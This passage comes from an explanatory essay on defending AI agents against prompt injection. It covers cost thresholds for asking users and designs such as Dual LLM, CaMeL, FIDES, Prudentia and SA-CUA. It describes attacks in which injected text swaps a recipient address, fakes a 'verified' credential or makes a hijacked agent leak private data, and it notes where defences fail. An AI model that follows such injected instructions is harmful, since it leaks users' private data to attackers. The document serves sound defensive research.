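
Reading the contracts without asking has an expected loss of a tenth of a cent in a clean session, about one cent with the exits closed, and 33 cents with sends checked. These losses are too small to justify a question that costs $1. With unchecked exits, the expected loss rises to $3, and the question is worth asking because it removes 89% of that loss.

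Leaking the bank statements would cause ten times the loss. Reading them without asking has an expected cost of one cent in a clean session and 13 cents with the exits closed, so the assistant can go ahead. With sends checked, the cost is about $3.30, so asking is worthwhile. With unchecked exits it is $30, far more than the $5 benefit of the read. Asking reduces that to about $3.30 and adds $1 for the question, for a total of about $4.30, which is slightly less than the benefit.

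The assistant should ask before reading the payroll records even in a clean session, where the expected loss is $2. This may be too strict if the exits really are closed, because most of the baseline risk comes from misdirected messages. After the assistant has read the quotes, the expected loss with closed exits is $26. Asking reduces this to just under $3, and the read is still worth making. With sends checked, about $72 would remain even after asking, and with unchecked exits the loss would be higher still, so the assistant should refuse in both cases.

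The cells where the assistant should ask are the least certain, because they depend on how well people answer. If people refuse at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, then after three quotes and with unchecked exits, asking is the best choice only for losses between about $760 and $4,500. For larger losses, the assistant should refuse to open the bank statements instead of asking.

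The table also doesn't count the request itself as evidence of a hijack. Under the earlier assumptions about how often honest and hijacked assistants open the bank statements unprompted, a request for them after three quotes raises the chance of a hijack from 0.6% to 5.7%. With unchecked exits, the thresholds are then $45 for asking the user and about $1,240 for refusing, which rules out opening the statements. With sends checked, they are about $365 and $11,600, so the harness should ask the user before it opens the statements.

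## Keeping untrusted text and private data apart so that fewer questions are needed

The assistant has to ask about the bank statements because one session holds the suppliers' text, the statements and a way to send data out. A company can avoid the question by arranging the work so that no model that has read the suppliers' text can influence what happens to the statements.

### A fresh session for the private part

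The simplest arrangement splits the task between two sessions. The first reads the quotes without access to company files. The second starts fresh with the three prices and opens the bank statements.

Brijesh Dongol has studied when such a division prevents leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models small agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text, and uses a proof assistant to check its theorems. It defines an agent as secure if an injection reveals nothing more to an attacker than the same agent would reveal with a model that ignored every injection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) applies this test to an agent that works in rounds, losing its tools when it reads untrusted text and regaining them in the next round. That agent leaks because the injection is still in its context when the tools return. Starting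 a fresh session in each round prevents this leak.

An agent's safety also depends on when it gives up its sending tool. If it reads an email and then a secret before giving up the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. If it gives up the tool between the two reads, the secret is safe, but the injection can first make it send any private data that was in memory when the session began. Dongol proves that withdrawing the tools no later than the first untrusted read is safe whatever the model does, as long as each injection causes only one tool call. Meta's one-way switch comes later, after the assistant has collected the quotes and before it opens the statements. Giving up email and web access at that point protects the statements, but not private notes that the session loaded from an earlier conversation.

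A fresh session can still be compromised if the first session hands it a summary that carries the injection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this with two agents, one that read untrusted content and another that held the dangerous tools. Injected content reached 63.7% of the first agent's summaries, even in a structured format, but few of those injections did any harm. Separating the agents made the system 323 times as resistant to attack, and adding the structured format reduced successful attacks to zero. According to the paper, this protection would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that still work inside the structured fields.

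*Twin Agent* (2026) instead limits how much text one agent can pass to another. An exploring agent reads the untrusted material and may send only short hints to the agent that acts. Allowing more text in the hints helps the acting agent complete more tasks but also gives an attacker more opportunity to influence it. The design greatly reduced successful attacks on three benchmarks, but it has no formal guarantee.

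The supplier comparison needs only three prices from the first session, and an ordinary program can check that each one is a number.

### A planner that never reads the text

The two-model pattern automates this separation within one task. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model that takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

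Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and returns only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model, which has the tools, receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it.

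Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the privileged model.

He also called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A hijacked summary could also persuade the user to copy a block of encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

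Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to send Bob a document. Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. An instruction hidden in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The planned steps still run as intended, but the document goes to the attacker.

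The quarantined model can also leak data that the controller gives it. In one of Dongol's agents, an injection makes the model quote the user's private notes in an answer that the agent had already planned to send. Labels on the answer prevent this by letting the controller refuse to send anything computed from private data.

Even a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model can expose private data. Dongol describes a support desk where the model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me", the model answers yes, and the desk sends out the order details. The fix is to have the model only extract the credential from the email, without seeing the correct one, and have ordinary code compare the two.

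### CaMeL and FIDES

To deal with the problem of Bob's address, DeepMind's CaMeL has the privileged model turn the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which source each value came from. If the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted and asks the user before sending the message, unless the user's policies already mark that address as trusted. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

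According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL can therefore forward a summary of an email, but it can't read a to-do list and carry out the tasks on it.

FIDES lets the planner see tool results, and hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the session's label stricter, so trusted fields stay visible. The planner can expand a variable to read the full text, but this taints the session. It can also query a quarantined model about the text and restrict the form of the answer.

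Costa and colleagues illustrate the second method with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner first has the quarantined model check whether there is an invitation, and accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the model put the date, time and participants into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The emails have influenced the planner by a single bit, which a company can decide is too little to require approval.

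This decision should depend on what a false yes would do. In Costa and colleagues' example, a false yes would add an unwanted meeting to the calendar, but at Dongol's support desk it would release a customer's data.

Hiding text makes strict policies less costly, though it doesn't make them free. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o and the policy checks switched on, the two planners completed these shares of the tasks:

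| Setting | Planner that reads everything | FIDES | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A planner can also make a poor decision because it doesn't read the hidden text. In one banking task, the agent had to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged by the amounts, which were visible, and never read the descriptions. It completed the task but would have missed a small payment with an alarming description.

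### Prudentia: a planner that knows the rules

The planner in FIDES has no access to the policies the harness will enforce, so it may expand a variable unnecessarily, after which every later action requires approval. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES to avoid this. Each tool's description includes the policy for that tool, and the planner tracks the session's current label. Before expanding a variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text, and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

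These changes affect only the planner's instructions and tools. The harness still checks every call, so a bad plan can lead to an extra question for the user or a failed task, but it can't bypass the policy.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted from then on. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the session becomes tainted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the planner can read it without taint and carry out all ten after a single question.

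Accepting the taint is sometimes better than endorsing the text. In one test, the user requested a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner determined that it would only have to display the results, so it read the text and accepted the taint without prompting the user.

The researchers use two measures of how much an agent depends on people. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of interventions across all the tasks that the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k interventions each:

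TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions)/(all tasks)

At k = 0, the agent must complete the task without asking for help. With no limit on k, the measure is the ordinary completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues say that flow-control systems had appeared to lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They object that such comparisons are between an agent that may never ask for help and an unprotected agent that effectively has every action approved.

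The next table shows the human-in-the-loop load on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. The first agent asks before every consequential call. Basic flow control, FIDES and Prudentia ask only when a call fails the policy check.

| Model | Ask every time | Basic flow control | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
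| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline figures come from different comparisons. Basic flow control needs up to 1.5 times fewer interventions than asking every time. With o4-mini, Prudentia needs 1.9 times fewer than FIDES. The two factors can't be multiplied, because FIDES already differs from basic flow control. Compared directly with asking every time, Prudentia needs 2.9 times fewer interventions with o3-mini.

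The benefit depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES and completed 72.7% of tasks without help, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. The load also excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails the tasks needing help gets a lower load. This makes FIDES look better than it should with GPT-4o, where it completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for basic flow control.

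Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites containing injections. They replaced every user's post with a hidden variable. No attack succeeded, whereas between 14.6% and 61.1% hijacked the unprotected agent, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also asked the user no questions, but this was an easy test of that because the user's tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent can do either without reading what anyone wrote.

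With GPT-4o, the extra planning raised the average cost of a task to between 3.9 and 6.3 cents, roughly four to ten times the cost with basic flow control. That is still far below the $1 cost of a question in the worked example.

### When the user endorses the wrong text

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user recognises every attack. A real user may endorse an email that contains an injection, and the planner then follows the injection in a session that the harness classifies as clean. That one mistake can authorise any number of actions. Separate approvals would give the user another chance to catch the attack before each action, although the user would grow more tired with each request.

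In the worked example, the chance of a leak after one untrusted page is 0.001. If the user would have refused 89% of pages that contain an attack, an endorsement lowers that chance to about 0.00011 and puts the ask threshold at roughly $10,100. A harness that relabels the page as trusted wrongly returns the threshold to its clean-session level of $1.12 million. If the user catches only 13.6% of attacks, the endorsement removes little of the risk. The harness should therefore record that the label came from an endorsement and raise the threshold only part of the way to the clean-session level.

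Separate approvals can be misused if they cover a tool instead of an exact call. In Dongol's example, Alice approves a reply to an email, but her approval permits whatever message the agent sends next. An injection makes the agent send her private data first, which uses up the permission, so the harness blocks the reply she wanted. If her approval covered only the exact text she saw, it wouldn't permit the injected message.

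Prudentia has no matching option to release private data for the rest of a session. The user may be willing to send the bank statements to the accountant but not to the third supplier, so Prudentia prompts the user about each message that its policies don't already allow.

### Endorsement without asking the user

A program can sometimes endorse a value without asking a person. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A screen mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers, so the agent first has to separate them. An earlier design, presented in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), uses the structure of a web page to find and hide its untrusted parts. SA-CUA starts by hiding everything in the content area, then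 reveals only the parts its rules identify as trusted.

Seip and colleagues had language models write the rules for both SA-CUA and the earlier design. SA-CUA hid all of the untrusted free text, while the earlier design left 37% to 44% of it visible. But SA-CUA also hid more than half of the trusted elements, which makes its screen harder to use. The earlier design hid about 5% of them.

The planner sees the masked screen, and a quarantined model reads the masked parts. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can't use that name until SA-CUA endorses it. To do this, SA-CUA derives the expected name from trusted sources, using a component that never sees the forum's suggestion, and a fixed program checks whether the two names match. An attacker can make the check fail but can't make it accept a name they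 chose. Asking another model whether the name looks right would be unsafe, because the forum text could influence that model's answer.

The trusted source depends on the kind of value, and may be the user's instruction, information the planner already has, a contact list, or an official package registry. SA-CUA breaks a shell command into parts and checks each one. Before it starts, it sends back requests that are too vague to check, such as "follow the instructions on screen".

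The following results are for Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked at least once in three runs. CaMeL-CUA is a version of CaMeL for computer screens.

| Test | Attacks that worked, no protection | Tasks completed, no protection | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent needn't read the injection | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Injection mixed into instructions the agent needs | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
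| Injection replaces a value the agent needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary computer tasks, no attack | n/a | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary web tasks, no attack | n/a | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected agent. In the third test, the false value had the same form as the true one, such as the address of a sender with a similar name, so restricting the form of the answer would not have stopped the attack. SA-CUA lost nearly half of the tasks in the last two rows, often because they required acting on information that no trusted source could confirm. For example, if the user asks for a used laptop in a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of its condition.

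These losses look large compared with the results of a good ordinary model. On ten tasks that the researchers considered hard, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's default safeguards resisted every attack and completed every task. But ten tasks can't show that it would resist an attacker who keeps trying, which is the case a fixed check is meant to cover.

A more serious limitation for private data is that SA-CUA doesn't track who may read what. It protects the agent's decisions from outsiders, but the agent could still put confidential information in a public post by mistake. A company that uses it for the bank statements would have to add a check on recipients.

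### The supplier quotes without a question

With these designs, the company can give the planner only the user's request to compare three quotes. The planner has the harness fetch the two web pages and the email into hidden variables, and gives each quote to a separate quarantined model that has no tools and no private data. Each model must return a price and a delivery time in days, as numbers. Because each model reads only one quote, text from the third supplier can't alter the first supplier's price. Willison describes a similar pattern for invoices, in which a separate sub-agent reads each one and reports only whether the file is relevant.

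The planner then opens the bank statements to find out what the company can afford. Its context contains no text from suppliers, so no supplier can have prompted the request. The ask threshold is still at its clean-session level of $1.12 million, so the assistant can open the $10,000 statements without asking the user. The planner works out a spending limit, and an ordinary program compares it with the three hidden prices and shows the user the result, so the planner never needs to see the prices.

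A simpler version would let the planner see the three numbers, but that is riskier because a supplier chose each of them. After three quotes in one context, the chance of a leak was about 0.003. Reading the statements without asking is better only if that chance is below about 0.00011, so passing on only numbers would have to make a leak at least 27 times less likely. If the 323-fold improvement from separating the agents in OpenClaw carried over, the ask threshold would be about $109,000. The assistant could then open the statements without asking, but it would have to ask about the payroll records, as it would in a clean session. That improvement may not carry over, because it was measured on a different system against a fixed set of attacks, so hiding the prices from the planner is safer.

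The user then chooses a supplier, and a new session that has never read the statements writes the reply. It should take the supplier's address from the company's own records or the authenticated sender field, since an address in the body of the email could be false, like Bob's. A hijacked reader can still return the wrong price for the quote it read, so someone should check the winning offer before placing the order.

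This arrangement works because the company knew in advance which facts it needed. Suppose the third supplier offers its price only with a 30% deposit. The form has no field for deposits, so the planner can't learn of the condition. The harness could display the full quote to the user, who can tell the assistant about the deposit in a new message. The user could also endorse the sentence, but might overlook something else in it. If the planner instead expands the variable and reads the email itself, the session is tainted and the harness has to ask the user.
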